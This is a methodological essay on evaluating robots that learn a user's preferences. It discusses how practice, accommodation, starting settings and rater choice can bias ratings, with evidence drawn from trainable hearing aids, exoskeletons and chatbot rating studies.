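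In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, much like the earlier one by Vicente and Matute, some of 86 medical students practiced making diagnoses with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of case. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI got 26% of these cases wrong, compared with 1% for the other students. For ambiguous cases that neither group had seen before, 76% of the AI group's answers fitted the AI's bias, compared with 39% of the other group's. But the unaided cases came in the next phase of the same experiment, so we can't tell from these results how long the bias would last.

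Corbett and Tangen followed 375 people for two months, each of whom firmly believed something false about psychology. One group discussed the belief with an AI that tried to correct it, another read a textbook passage, and a third chatted with an AI about something neutral. In a reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the AI-corrected group's belief was 36.6 points lower than the neutral group's on a 100-point scale right after the conversation, and still 20.8 points lower two months later. If changes in preferences about robots last as long as these corrections did, most of the change would remain after a washout of a few weeks.

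The gap between the groups shrank by 15.8 points, but the corrected group's belief rose by only 6.0 points. The other 9.8 points, about 62% of the change, came from the neutral group, whose false belief weakened without any correction. Part of that decline may be a statistical artifact, because the researchers picked each person's strongest false belief, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. People also dropped out of the neutral group more often. Still, a shrinking difference between two groups does not mean that the treated group has returned to its starting point.

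Researchers could make the same mistake when checking a washout. Suppose that after two weeks, people who used robot A accept a cup passing 20 centimeters from their face, while people who used robot B want 40. A month later, both groups accept 25. The bias formula contains only the difference between the carryovers, so the crossover comparison may now be fair on this measure. But if everyone wanted 40 centimeters before the study, neither group has returned to its original preference, and people will rate both robots in the second period by a changed standard. Researchers can detect this only if they recorded people's preferences before the study.

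### First-period ratings and longer sequences

Analyzing only the first period avoids carryover between the robots, because nobody has used the other robot yet. Researchers must choose this analysis before they see the results, unlike in the two-stage procedure. The analysis loses most of the precision of a crossover trial. In the survey about government spending, the standard error was 0.033 with both periods and 0.070 with the first alone. In a robot study with 24 people, only twelve would rate each robot in the first period, so a few generous raters could decide the outcome. It still makes sense to report the first-period result alongside the combined one. Ho and Min caution that a difference between the periods can be chance, and that similar results can come from biases that happen to cancel.

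Longer sequences can cancel some kinds of carryover. In one common design, half the people use A, B and B again, and the other half use B, A and A again. Consider again two equally good robots, with λA = −1 and λB = 0:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | A: 5 | B: 4 | B: 5 |
| B, A, A | B: 5 | A: 5 | A: 4 |

Both robots average 4.67, so the false lead is gone. The carryovers cancel because each robot now has one rating that followed A and one that followed B.

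The 4 in the bottom right corner assumes that having used A lowers the next rating even when the next robot is A again. But a person who has learned to reach at the right moment for A should find more time with A easier. If they rate it 6 instead, A averages 5.33 and leads by 0.67, which is worse than the false lead of 0.5 in the two-period design. Penn State's *15.5* calls this complex carryover, because the effect of the earlier robot depends on which robot comes next. Accommodation to a particular robot will often be complex in this sense. Even simple carryover can bias the three-period estimate if it lasts for two periods.

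Ho and Min propose randomizing again before the second period, so that some people stay with the same robot and others switch. In the same example, and with the 6 for people who stay with A, the average ratings would be:

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier robot | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After using A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After using B | 5 | 5 | 0 |

This design shows that A gets higher ratings only from people who have already practiced with it, which a single average would hide. These people may have got used to A, or practice may have helped them notice something A was doing right, as with the arm that paused beside its owner's hand. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

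Participants can also return to the first robot at the end. Penn State's *15.3* describes a four-period design with the sequences ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA, the first two of which end this way. Everyone uses each robot twice, and across the four groups each robot follows itself as often as it follows the other.

Suppose Ana rates A 6, then rates B 4, and then goes back to A. If she rates A 6 again, she still approves of it after trying a real alternative, so her approval is closer to what she would want on informed reflection. If she now rates A 4, she may have discovered with B that she likes wider trips, or she may be out of practice with A. A few more days with A should help to distinguish these explanations, because a rating that fell for lack of practice should recover. Comparing her with people who started and finished with B would show how much of the decline was general boredom.

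Even a second 6 could mean either that Ana wanted A's behavior all along or that she adjusted to A in the first period and stayed adjusted. Longer trials also cost more and, as Koner notes, lose more participants.

### Before the first period

In a study of reward learning, something important has already happened when the first period begins. Each participant has demonstrated the task, often by guiding the arm by hand for an hour or more. The teaching session can leave its own carryover. Let eA and eB be its effects on later ratings of the two robots. Everyone taught before using either robot, so these effects are present in both orders, and the estimate becomes

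estimated lead = (τA − τB) + (eA − eB) − (λA − λB)/2.

If teaching makes people one point more comfortable with A than with B, A gains a one-point advantage that changing the order of the robots won't remove. Letting people teach both robots equally, as in the swap between Ana and Ben, could bring eA and eB closer together.

That would not help if the teaching session changed the demonstrations. The cautious person whose robot arm was set to fast by default would still give robot A a 6 and the control a 4, whichever they used first. With no carryover between robots, a crossover trial would correctly measure robot A's 2-point lead, even though the inferred reward is wrong according to this person's original ranking.

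A washout between the demonstrations and the first period would not correct the reward, because the software has already learned it. The washout might expose the problem if the habit of leaning faded and the close trips began to bother the person again. If the person's preference had changed permanently, the trial would show no sign of a problem.

Randomization therefore has to start before teaching. Researchers could collect demonstrations before people have used any robot arm, for instance by filming them handing cups to one another, although robots find it harder to learn from these recordings. They could also randomly assign the default setting an arm has while people teach it, as hearing-aid researchers have done in crossover trials where wearers trained the same device from different starting settings.

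## Learning the same preference from opposite starting points

A device that has learned what someone wants should end up with the same settings wherever it started. Researchers can test this by giving a person two devices with opposite starting settings and letting both learn. If the learned settings still differ, something besides the person's preference influenced them. This design tests the inferred preference, while most designs test whether people approve of a robot.

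The earlier retraining example, in which living with an arm whose speed weight is r moved the weight in a person's demonstrations from 0.3 to 0.3 + k(r − 0.3), shows what such a test can measure. After one retraining, an arm that started at 0.8 has a weight of 0.3 + 0.5k, and an arm that started at 0.1 has a weight of 0.3 − 0.2k. The gap between them was 0.7 and is now 0.7k, so

k = remaining gap ÷ starting gap.

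Because the 0.3 cancels out, researchers don't need to know the person's true weight to estimate how strongly the starting point affects what the robot learns.

### Hearing aids that started too loud or too quiet

The best evidence comes from hearing aids. An aid's gain is how much it amplifies sound, in decibels (dB), and audiologists usually set it with a formula based on a hearing test. A trainable aid then records how the wearer adjusts the volume and gradually changes its default to match. Earlier studies had mostly concluded that people preferred the prescribed gain, but Mueller (2014), in *Siemens Expert Series*, points out that almost all of them had also started people at that gain.

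Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008), in *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, had 22 experienced hearing-aid users wear trainable aids that started 6 dB above the prescribed gain for 10 to 14 days and 6 dB below it for another 10 to 14 days, in random order. According to Walravens (2019), in *Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice*, the researchers encouraged them to adjust the volume whenever they needed to but did not tell them that the aids were learning.

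Among the 12 people in the main analysis, the learned gain averaged about 4 dB above the prescription after the high start and 5 dB below it after the low start. Three quarters of the 12 dB starting gap therefore remained (p < 0.001). Ordinary inconsistency is too small to explain that gap, because most people varied by only 2 to 3 dB when they repeated similar adjustments in a laboratory.

The researchers excluded the other ten people because the volume control may have stopped them from reaching the gain they wanted. It could move only 8 dB either way from the start, so the range relative to the prescription was −2 to +14 dB from the high start and −14 to +2 dB from the low one. Someone who always wanted 5 dB above the prescription would have hit the limit in the low-start trial and been excluded despite having a stable preference. The exclusions may therefore have exaggerated the influence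 of the start. Mueller later reported averages of 2 to 3 dB above the prescription and 4 to 5 dB below, without saying which participants they describe. Those averages would still be at least half as far apart as the two starts.

Mueller reports no correlation between hours of use and the amount of learning, which suggests that the aids weren't just slow to learn. If they had been, they should have learned more from people who wore them longer.

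The order of the two starting points didn't matter either. People who had spent two weeks with the louder hearing aids did not turn the quieter ones up to match, as they probably would have if the first pair had permanently changed how loud they liked things. But the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate carryover effect.

Participants rated the loudness as more appropriate and more satisfying in the low-start trial. So they seem to have left the louder aids at a gain they liked less, although they could have turned them down. Some of the difference may come from how the aids sounded before training, because participants filled in the questionnaire at both the start and the end of each trial. Still, a study that collected only ratings would have favored the low start and missed that the same people had trained the aids to such different gains.

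### Noticing a difference without minding it

Perhaps many people find a wide range of settings acceptable. They would turn a loud hearing aid down, or a quiet one up, only until it reached that range. The two aids would learn different settings, but neither would be wrong, and the person would not have accommodated either.

Keidser, Dillon and Convery (2008), in *The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments*, found evidence for this kind of indifference. In a laboratory, 24 people with hearing loss adjusted bass, treble and overall volume for 12 listening situations, from two different starting settings. They did this in five rounds, each beginning where the previous one had ended. According to Walravens, people changed the gain by more than 4 dB on average in the first round, but most changed it by less than 1 dB in later rounds. If they had stayed near the start only because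 they were cautious or short of time, they should have kept adjusting it.

Half of the listeners then compared pairs of settings from within the preferred range, ten times per pair. Ten of these 12 listeners (83%) could reliably tell apart the average settings that people had reached from the two starting points, but only three (25%) reliably preferred one. Listeners with reliable preferences had also been less influenced by the starting point.

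The starting settings in this experiment differed in the balance of bass and treble, while those in the field trial differed in overall volume, and people seem to care more about volume. In *Consistency of Hearing Aid Setting Preference in Simulated Real-World Environments* (Walravens, Keidser and Hickson, 2020), 52 adults compared pairs of settings ten times each. A preference counted as consistent if the person chose the same setting at least nine times. Participants had consistent preferences in 65% of the volume comparisons and 58% of the bass and treble comparisons. 90% of participants consistently preferred one of two volumes only 3 dB apart in at least one of the four sound environments. Indifference is therefore less likely to explain a 9 dB gap in volume than a gap in the balance of bass and treble.

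But people may have a preference and not act on it. Walravens and colleagues cite an experiment in which speech had to stand out from the noise by about 3 dB more before people judged it better, and by 6 to 8 dB more before they would visit a clinic for the improvement. A device that learns only from adjustments can't detect a preference if the user doesn't think it's worth making an adjustment.

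### Separating indifference from accommodation

Repeated blind comparisons can help separate these explanations. In the experiment with 52 adults, the computer randomly assigned the two settings to buttons A and B each time, and people switched between them as often as they liked before voting. Someone choosing at random would have only about a 2% chance of picking the same setting in at least nine of ten votes.

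A consistent preference could still have come from using the device. To find out, researchers should have people compare the same two settings before using either device and again after each one. Suppose that one setting is 4 dB above the prescription and the other is 5 dB below. Three invented people might choose the louder one this many times out of ten:

| | Before either device | After the loud start | After the quiet start |
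|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prefers quiet but rarely adjusts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets used to each device | 5 | 9 | 1 |

All three people could leave each hearing aid close to its starting setting. For the first person, both learned settings are fine. For the second, the louder setting is wrong by their ranking at every stage. The third person's preference has changed twice, which is accommodation. Each learned setting is correct only by the ranking they held after using that device.

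People can also become indifferent as they use a robot. Someone who at first chose the quieter setting in nine of ten comparisons, and later in only five of ten, has stopped minding the louder one. Without the first set of comparisons, researchers would conclude that this person never cared about the noise.

An even split can also occur because people get bored, or judge by comfort one time and clarity the next. In *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) let listeners answer "better", "worse" or "no different", so they could at least report indifference directly.

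### Two years of habit against a new default

People who have used a device for years already have a starting point of their own. Mueller and Hornsby (2014), in *Trainable Hearing Aids*, tested whether it would pull them back. Their 20 participants had all worn hearing aids for at least two years and were satisfied with them, although the aids' gain was well below the prescription, especially for soft sounds. The researchers gave them new trainable aids set to the prescribed gain. (Mueller was a consultant for Siemens, which made the aids.)

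After two weeks, participants were using about 5 to 10 dB more gain for soft and conversational speech than in their old settings. Each had made at least 130 adjustments, so they had not ignored the controls. The old settings still had some influence, since people whose previous aids gave far less gain than prescribed also tended to train the new ones below the prescription.

These people had been satisfied with much less gain, so their earlier approval did not mean that their old setting was the best one, or the only one they would accept. But the study doesn't establish that they really wanted the new gain, because everyone started at the prescription. Mueller and Hornsby themselves doubt that people would have trained the new aids up to the prescribed level if they had started at their old gain.

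Walravens later ran a field trial with 23 people from the comparison experiment. They too started at the prescription, but this time the researchers told them that the aids would try to learn from their adjustments. Of those who made adjustments, half had trained their aids away from the prescription after two weeks and 61% after six weeks. If indifference keeps people near the prescription, those with consistent preferences in the laboratory should have been more likely to move away from it, but the laboratory results did not predict who moved. This is only weak evidence against indifference, because the trial was small and someone who consistently prefers the prescribed setting has no reason to change it.

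### Opposite starts for a robot arm

For the cup-carrying arm, researchers could randomly assign each person a default that makes either fast, close trips or slow, wide ones. After a week or two, the person would demonstrate or correct the trip, and the software would infer their reward. Each person could then repeat the process with the other default, as in the hearing-aid trial. Giving each person only one default would avoid carryover, but the study could no longer measure the gap between the rewards inferred for the same person under the two defaults.

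Corrections and demonstrations may give different results. Suppose a person is happy with any clearance between 30 and 60 centimeters. If the arm starts at 10 centimeters, they push it out to 30 and stop. If it starts at 80, they pull it in to 60. The gap shrinks from 70 centimeters to 30, so the formula gives k = 0.43, although the person hasn't accommodated either arm. A person who demonstrates a whole trip by hand doesn't start from the arm's own path, so this effect should matter less. A gap that also appears in the demonstrations would be stronger evidence that living with the arm had changed the person.

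The controls must also let people reach the same behavior from both defaults, or the researchers will have to exclude participants, as happened in the hearing-aid study. The software should start its inference from the same probabilities in both conditions. If those probabilities favor the current default, the learned rewards can differ even when the demonstrations are identical.

Researchers should compare the two sets of learned weights and the trips they produce in several kitchens, and should also collect ratings of both arms. Suppose one arm has learned to pass at 20 centimeters and the other at 50, and the person rates each a 6 after living with it. If the person consistently chooses the 50-centimeter trip in blind comparisons, before and after using each arm, then the 20-centimeter arm has learned the wrong reward and something other than correct learning must explain its 6. The ratings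 alone would suggest that both arms had succeeded.

### When both arms agree on the wrong reward

Two arms can also converge because the same bias affects both. Perhaps the arm is heavy, and guiding it along a wide path is tiring, so everyone demonstrates closer trips than they want. Suppose this adds 0.1 to the speed weight in every demonstration:

0.3 + 0.1 + k(r − 0.3).

If k is 0.5, repeated retraining brings both arms to 0.5, whether they started at 0.1 or 0.8. Both are wrong by 0.2, because the feedback between person and robot has doubled the original bias of 0.1. Comparing the two arms can't reveal this, since the bias and the person's true weight both cancel when one arm is subtracted from the other.

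People might also get used to robot arms in general, whatever the default. *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing-aid users* (2008) reports that new users with greater hearing loss were still adapting to amplification 13 months after their first fitting. Someone new to robots might likewise become comfortable with closer trips over a year. Two arms that learned during that year could then learn the same ranking, but one that differs from the person's original ranking.

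Convergence is even less informative if the software learns nearly the same reward for everyone. Researchers should therefore check that the rewards learned from one person's two starting points agree more closely than rewards learned from different people. In *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility*, Nelson, Perry and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when 30 people adjusted simulated hearing aids. Each person chose similar settings when they repeated the task, but the settings differed greatly between people. However, every trial began at that person's prescribed setting, because earlier studies had found that the starting point affects the result. Some of the consistency may therefore have come from always starting in the same place.

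Researchers could check for a shared bias by adding a third group who demonstrate the task before using any robot. If both trained arms end up carrying the cup closer than this group's demonstrations imply, using an arm has probably changed what people want or how they demonstrate it. But if the arm is too heavy to guide along a wide path, the third group's demonstrations will have the same bias unless that group carries the cup without the arm.

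## Naive and experienced evaluators

People who rate a robot before they have practiced with it have had no time to get used to it. If these naive evaluators like the kitchen arm as much as experienced evaluators do, practice probably isn't the reason for its high ratings. If the experienced evaluators like it more, what we can conclude depends on who they are. Researchers can compare:

- The same people before and after practice. Differences between strict and generous raters then cancel, but anything else that changed over the same time gets mixed up with practice. The novelty may have worn off, or the arm may have kept learning.
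- People who have practiced and other people who haven't. Everyone rates the arm only once, so nobody can be swayed by their own earlier rating. But people who have used an arm for a month are the ones who didn't give up on it.
- Complete beginners and people who are new to this arm but have used others. The second group can already judge where a moving arm will go, and they compare the new arm with the old ones. Their ratings reflect a general skill with robots, even though they are naive about this one.

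Dropouts alone can create a gap between beginners' and experienced users' ratings. Suppose ten people take the arm home. Five rate it 6 on the first day and five rate it 3, so the average is 4.5. The five who rated it 3 return it within a week, and a month later the other five still rate it 6. Experienced users seem to like the arm 1.5 points more than beginners do, although nobody's rating has changed. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the remaining five people's ratings with their own first ratings.

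### Training and customization in one experiment

The clearest evidence on the effects of practice comes from exoskeletons, wearable frames with motors that add force to the wearer's movements. Like the weights in a robot arm's reward, their settings can be the same for everyone or fitted to one person. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, taught 15 beginners to walk on a treadmill with a motorized brace on each ankle. They measured the participants' breathing to calculate how much energy each person used.

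On the first day, everyone walked with the motors applying no torque (twisting force) and then with a generic setting, the average of the settings that had worked best for ten earlier volunteers. Five training days followed, each with 72 minutes of practice. The researchers randomly assigned five people to each of three groups:

- The static group practiced only with the generic setting. A sound every two minutes signaled a new setting, so these people didn't know that nothing was changing.
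- In the continued-optimization group, an algorithm customized the settings. It tried variations for two minutes each, ranked them by energy use and moved toward the best ones. Each day it carried on from the previous day's result.
- The re-optimization group had the same algorithm, but it restarted from the same initial setting every day.

People in the two customized groups also returned to the generic setting every 18 minutes. Because that setting never changed, any lasting improvement with it had to come from the person.

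| Energy saved compared with no torque | Generic setting | Customized setting |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 people, before training | 10% | |
| Continued optimization, after training | 31% | 39% |
| Static, after training | 28% | |
| Re-optimization, after training | 17.5% | 11.6% |

Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the 39% saving to training and about a quarter to customization. The generic setting saved 10% at the start and 31% after training, and customization added another 8 points.

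This split is approximate, because the 10% is an average over all 15 people while the 31% and 39% come from five. The static group eventually saved almost as much with the generic setting as the continued-optimization group did. But some people in the static group had already saved a lot on the first day, so the group's improvement was not statistically significant.

The quarter attributed to customization may also have little to do with differences between people. On average, the customized settings used about 26% more torque than the generic one and peaked slightly later in the stride, and the timing of the peak hardly varied between people. The generic setting came from volunteers who had practiced for only two days, which probably explains its lower torque. A generic setting based on fully trained people might have captured much of the 8 points, just as a well-chosen fixed weight did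 about as well as a personal one in Bhat and Shi's search game. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, list good generic settings, individual fitting and mutual adaptation as sources of the benefits of such algorithms. Letting each person try another trained person's settings would help separate the effect of good generic settings from that of individual fitting.

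### What beginners might have missed

The experiment could not show what the customized settings would have done for complete beginners, because the algorithm found those settings during training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic setting | 10% | 31% |
| Customized setting | ? | 39% |

If the missing number were 18%, customization would add 8 points for beginners and trained users alike. If it were 10%, customization would help only after practice. If it were 5%, a test on beginners would have favored the generic setting, even though the customized one would be better for them after training. Poggensee and Collins note that novices often can't accept high torques, which makes 18% less likely. Naive evaluators may similarly undervalue a robot with the correct reward if they need practice to benefit from what it does.

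Unequal practice could have affected the comparison after training too. People in the continued-optimization group spent only two of every 18 training minutes on the generic setting and much of the rest on settings close to their customized one, which could have exaggerated the customized setting's lead. However, the static group practiced only with the generic setting and did not save more with it, so more practice probably would not have closed the gap.

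People in the re-optimization group saved less energy with their customized settings than with the generic one, and less with the generic one than the other groups did. The algorithm had little time to find good settings in a single day. The constant variation may also have kept people from learning to use any setting well. Poggensee and Collins suggest that participants may have adopted one cautious way of walking that worked with every setting.

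An own-reward robot that keeps changing while its user practices could have the same problem. The user might rate it below a fixed control even if it ends up with the correct reward. Researchers can prevent this by stopping the learning and then giving people time to practice with the final version.

### Saving energy and liking the robot

These results don't show how much of a person's approval comes from practice. Poggensee and Collins did not measure preferences, although they report that many participants disliked the assistance at first and had a higher opinion of it by the end. People who initially found the generic setting too strong became more comfortable with it. One participant left early because of discomfort, and the researchers kept that person's results. With only five people per group, a single dropout could noticeably change an average rating.

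Energy use is also a poor substitute for approval. In the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023), the engineer Elliott Rouse says people are "very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate". *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* (2017) reports that people trying two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton did not always prefer the one that saved more energy. Some liked the one that felt the same at every step.

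Other measures of how well people walk can also conflict with preference. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) studied nine stroke survivors who walked with a device that electrically stimulated their calf muscles. They modeled how each person's gait and preferences depended on the strength and timing of the stimulation. The settings that were best for gait did poorly on preference, and vice versa.

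### How much practice is enough

To decide when someone counted as experienced, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to energy use with the generic setting,

E(t) = E_final + D × e^(−t/T),

where t is minutes of assisted walking, D is how far energy use starts above its final level, and T determines how fast it falls. They called people experts once the curve came within 5% of its final level. This took 109 minutes for all 15 people together, 131 minutes for the continued-optimization group and 218 for the static group.

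The re-optimization group plateaued after only 81 minutes, but at a worse level than the other two groups. People can therefore stop improving without having learned to use a robot well, so a stable rating doesn't prove that someone has had enough of the right kind of practice.

The time needed also depends on the measure. The mechanical power people drew from the exoskeleton took 175 minutes to settle. In the continued-optimization group, energy use with the customized settings took 330 minutes, and the torque the algorithm chose was still rising when the study ended.

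Adaptation times are very different for other devices. People using the hip exoskeleton adapted in less than five minutes, as measured by energy use. In *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking* (2025), people reported less physical and mental effort over a session of about 20 minutes, with no significant change after the second of three short walks. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* (2025) found no significant adaptation to a motorless back-support exoskeleton in 75 minutes, but could not rule out slower changes over days or weeks.

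So researchers can't use a practice time from another device. They could instead have people rate the kitchen arm every few days until the ratings level off. People may learn to take the cup smoothly within an hour but need weeks to feel at ease with the arm, so the researchers should track skill and comfort separately.

### Preferences change with experience

The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* describes a 2022 experiment in which Kim Ingraham and colleagues let people choose their own ankle-exoskeleton settings. Participants walked on a treadmill and touched points on a blank grid. One axis controlled the torque and the other controlled its timing, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. First-time users took an average of one minute and 45 seconds to settle on a preferred point.

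These first-time users chose stronger assistance as they gained experience. People who had already used exoskeletons chose much stronger assistance than the first-time users did. Selection could partly explain this difference between the groups, since people who dislike strong assistance may be more likely to quit using exoskeletons. But it can't explain why the same beginners chose stronger assistance as the experiment went on. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* (2021) also reports that experienced users can comfortably walk with larger torques than naive ones.

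An exoskeleton that had learned these beginners' first choices perfectly would soon have been too weak for them, because its reward would match their ranking before practice but not afterwards. Practice can make assistance more useful as well as more familiar. In Poggensee and Collins's experiment, the same generic setting saved people more energy after training. So the change in ranking need not mean that the beginners had lowered their standards.

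Even a setting that beginners choose themselves can feel strange to them. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 novices used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. After about five minutes of walking with the device and a short introduction to the controls, they took an average of 11 minutes to find the setting they liked best. These settings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. Walking with them took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors applying no torque.

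The novices also answered questions about how much they felt in control of their walking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.80 with no torque and 0.49 with the settings they had just chosen. Schäfer and colleagues think the novices' short experience with the exoskeleton may be part of the reason. If so, ratings of this kind from novices would favor a device that does nothing over one that uses the settings they chose.

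Schäfer and colleagues started everyone at the same setting, and some people explored in only one direction from it. The researchers recommend random starting settings for future studies without guidance. They also call for studies of the sense of control among people with different amounts of experience.

### Learning settings from comparisons

Other researchers have an algorithm learn from people's choices between settings, which is closer to learning a reward from demonstrations. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested an early method of this kind, described in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, on an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. People said which of two ways of walking they preferred and could suggest improvements. The researchers chose comparisons because people find it hard to give reliable scores to something as unfamiliar as walking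 in an exoskeleton.

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) updated the weights of a reward function after each choice a participant made. The researchers then offered participants their learned setting and an altered version of it, and most consistently chose the learned one. This is good evidence that the reward matched how they ranked the settings at the time, but the Michigan results suggest that the same test could come out differently after more practice. Repeating the test some weeks later, with the learned setting unchanged, would show whether it still suited them.

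Recent studies handle practice differently. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) gave five people a practice session, then ran the whole learning procedure twice, each time from scratch. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) let nine people decide when they had tried each setting long enough to judge it. This may give better-informed answers, but someone who takes longer with unfamiliar settings will also get more practice with them.

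### When practice matters more than personalization

*The impact of gait pattern personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2026) did collect ratings, and found a large effect of time and no clear benefit from personalization. Ten people wore an exoskeleton that moved their legs and hips through three fixed walking patterns. One was the person's own gait as predicted from their height, weight, age, gender and speed, another was an average of many people's gaits, and the third was the recorded gait of one randomly chosen person. Participants walked with each pattern for two minutes, in varying orders, after about two minutes of moving freely in the exoskeleton.

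Comfort ratings averaged 3.3 out of 7 for the personalized pattern, 4.1 for the average one and 3.7 for the random one, with no significant differences. But people rated the third pattern they tried 1.4 points more comfortable than the first, and 1.9 points more similar to their own way of walking, whichever pattern it was. The forces at the knees did not change significantly from the first trial to the third, so people may have felt more comfortable without moving any more smoothly with the machine.

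The study shows that a few minutes of experience can change ratings by more than a point, so the personalized pattern might have looked like a success if everyone had tried it last. The study doesn't show that a correct reward is worthless, because the software didn't collect people's preferences, and when the researchers tested its predictions on recorded gaits, they were no more accurate overall than the average pattern.

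### Comparing equally practiced robots

Ana can hardly be a naive evaluator of the kitchen arm after spending an hour guiding it by hand, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with these exoskeletons. If she also spent an hour teaching Ben's arm, she would at least have the same experience with both before she first rates them.

Suppose an evaluator doesn't know which arm was trained for her but rates it higher at first contact. Practice can't explain that preference, so it is good evidence for the learned reward. If she rates the arms equally, the result is much harder to interpret, because her arm may do something that becomes useful only with practice, such as pausing beside the hand of someone reading a newspaper.

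If she later rates her own arm higher than she did at first, researchers learn only that experience matters. To find out whether the reward matters too, they also need her rating of Ben's arm after the same amount of practice.

Researchers could shorten this practice by recruiting people who have used other robot arms for months. Poggensee and Collins similarly suggest keeping a pool of trained exoskeleton users, and expect that some skill may transfer from one exoskeleton to another. Experienced people would need less practice with each new arm, so differences in practice would probably distort the comparison less. But their preferences may already reflect the arms they used before, and an arm that suits them may move too fast or come too close for a beginner.

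## Ratings by people who never used the robot

Third-party raters, who have neither taught nor used the kitchen arm, can't have got used to it and have no reason to think it learned from them. If Ana gives her arm a 6, researchers could show the arm to these raters and see whether they approve too. But the raters don't know what Ana wants, which is what the arm's software had to learn.

### Three questions for an outsider

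Suppose Ana guided the arm past her face at a distance of 50 centimeters, and it now passes at 20. After two weeks she leans back without thinking and gives it a 6. Researchers could ask someone who watches a video of this:

- Is this good behavior? The outsider might say no, because they wouldn't want a hot cup that close. This tells us about their taste, not Ana's.
- Would Ana like it? She looks relaxed, so the outsider says yes, and they are right. But a perfect guess only reproduces Ana's 6, including whatever accommodation went into it.
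- Does it match what Ana demonstrated, or the wishes she recorded before she met the arm? It doesn't, because she kept the cup 30 centimeters farther away.

Only the question about Ana's demonstrations or recorded wishes helps show whether the inferred reward is correct, because raters answer it by comparing the arm's behavior with a standard that came from Ana and that her later adjustment can't change.

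Researchers don't always keep these questions apart. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside annotators judged conversations "as if they were the users", which could mean imagining themselves in the conversation or guessing the user's taste. Asking whether behavior is good is also ambiguous, because the question can be about quality or preference. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) separate the two in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, since a reader can dislike a kind of story and still think it is a good one.

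Ana's accommodation can also affect an outsider's rating if she appears in the video. When she leans back at the right moment, the trip looks smooth, and the outsider may credit the arm. Researchers could avoid this by showing only the arm, the cup and a motionless figure in the chair.

### How well outsiders guess a user's ratings

In Miyoshi, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), *User Experience Estimation in Human-Robot Interaction via Multi-Instance Learning*, 22 people had ten short conversations each with two robots that an operator controlled remotely. One robot was meant to annoy, for instance by interrupting or answering late, and the other was meant to please, sometimes with music and dancing. After each conversation, people answered 15 questions on a 7-point scale. Seven outsiders then watched videos, with sound, of the 12 people who had agreed to share them. The outsiders saw how two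 of these people had answered and guessed the answers of the other ten.

The outsiders guessed users' exact answers about 23% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. When the researchers merged the scale into low (1–2), middle (3–5) and high (6–7), the outsiders were right about 64% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The second comparison is a little generous because the middle group covers three of the seven points, so someone who always guessed "middle" would be right 43% of the time if users spread their answers evenly. The robots were also designed to be pleasant or annoying, which is much easier to notice than a cup passing ten centimeters too close.

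Outsiders did somewhat better when everyone wanted the same thing from the robot. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people follow a robot to a destination in virtual reality. The robot sometimes spun on the spot or drove the wrong way. These users rated its competence from 1 to 5, and 100 outsiders tried to guess the ratings from eight-second reconstructions. Outsiders who saw a moving map of the robot, the user and their surroundings guessed the exact rating 40% of the time, and those who also saw a rendering of the user's face did so 42% of the time. Those who saw only the face were right 19% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

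The map included the robot's destination, which users didn't know at the start. An outsider could therefore see that the robot was going the wrong way and guess a low rating without knowing anything about the user. People differ in how close they want a cup to pass, so a map of the kitchen would help an outsider less.

In both studies, programs trained on users' ratings guessed those ratings better than the outsiders did. This does not help separate correct reward learning from accommodation. If people give a robot a 6 partly because they have got used to it, a program trained on their ratings will learn to predict the 6.

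### Chatbot users and their readers

Larger comparisons come from conversational systems, where an outsider can read exactly what the user read. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, started from 1,920 conversations with four chatbots, in which users played someone in an assigned emotional situation. Users then rated the chatbot, and the researchers collected three outside ratings for each conversation. Users' and outsiders' ratings of individual conversations correlated at only 0.32.

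Much of this may be noise, since the outsiders hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.05 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat 0.11 as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters could not correlate with anything much above 0.5, however well the raters understood the users.

Users and outsiders agreed much more when their scores were averaged over many conversations. The correlation between their average scores for the chatbots was 0.97, although the rank correlation was only 0.61 and not statistically significant. Outsiders could identify one chatbot as clearly different but missed finer differences that users had noticed. A panel of outsiders might likewise spot a bad robot arm, but judging whether Ana's arm suits her means judging a single case rather than an average.

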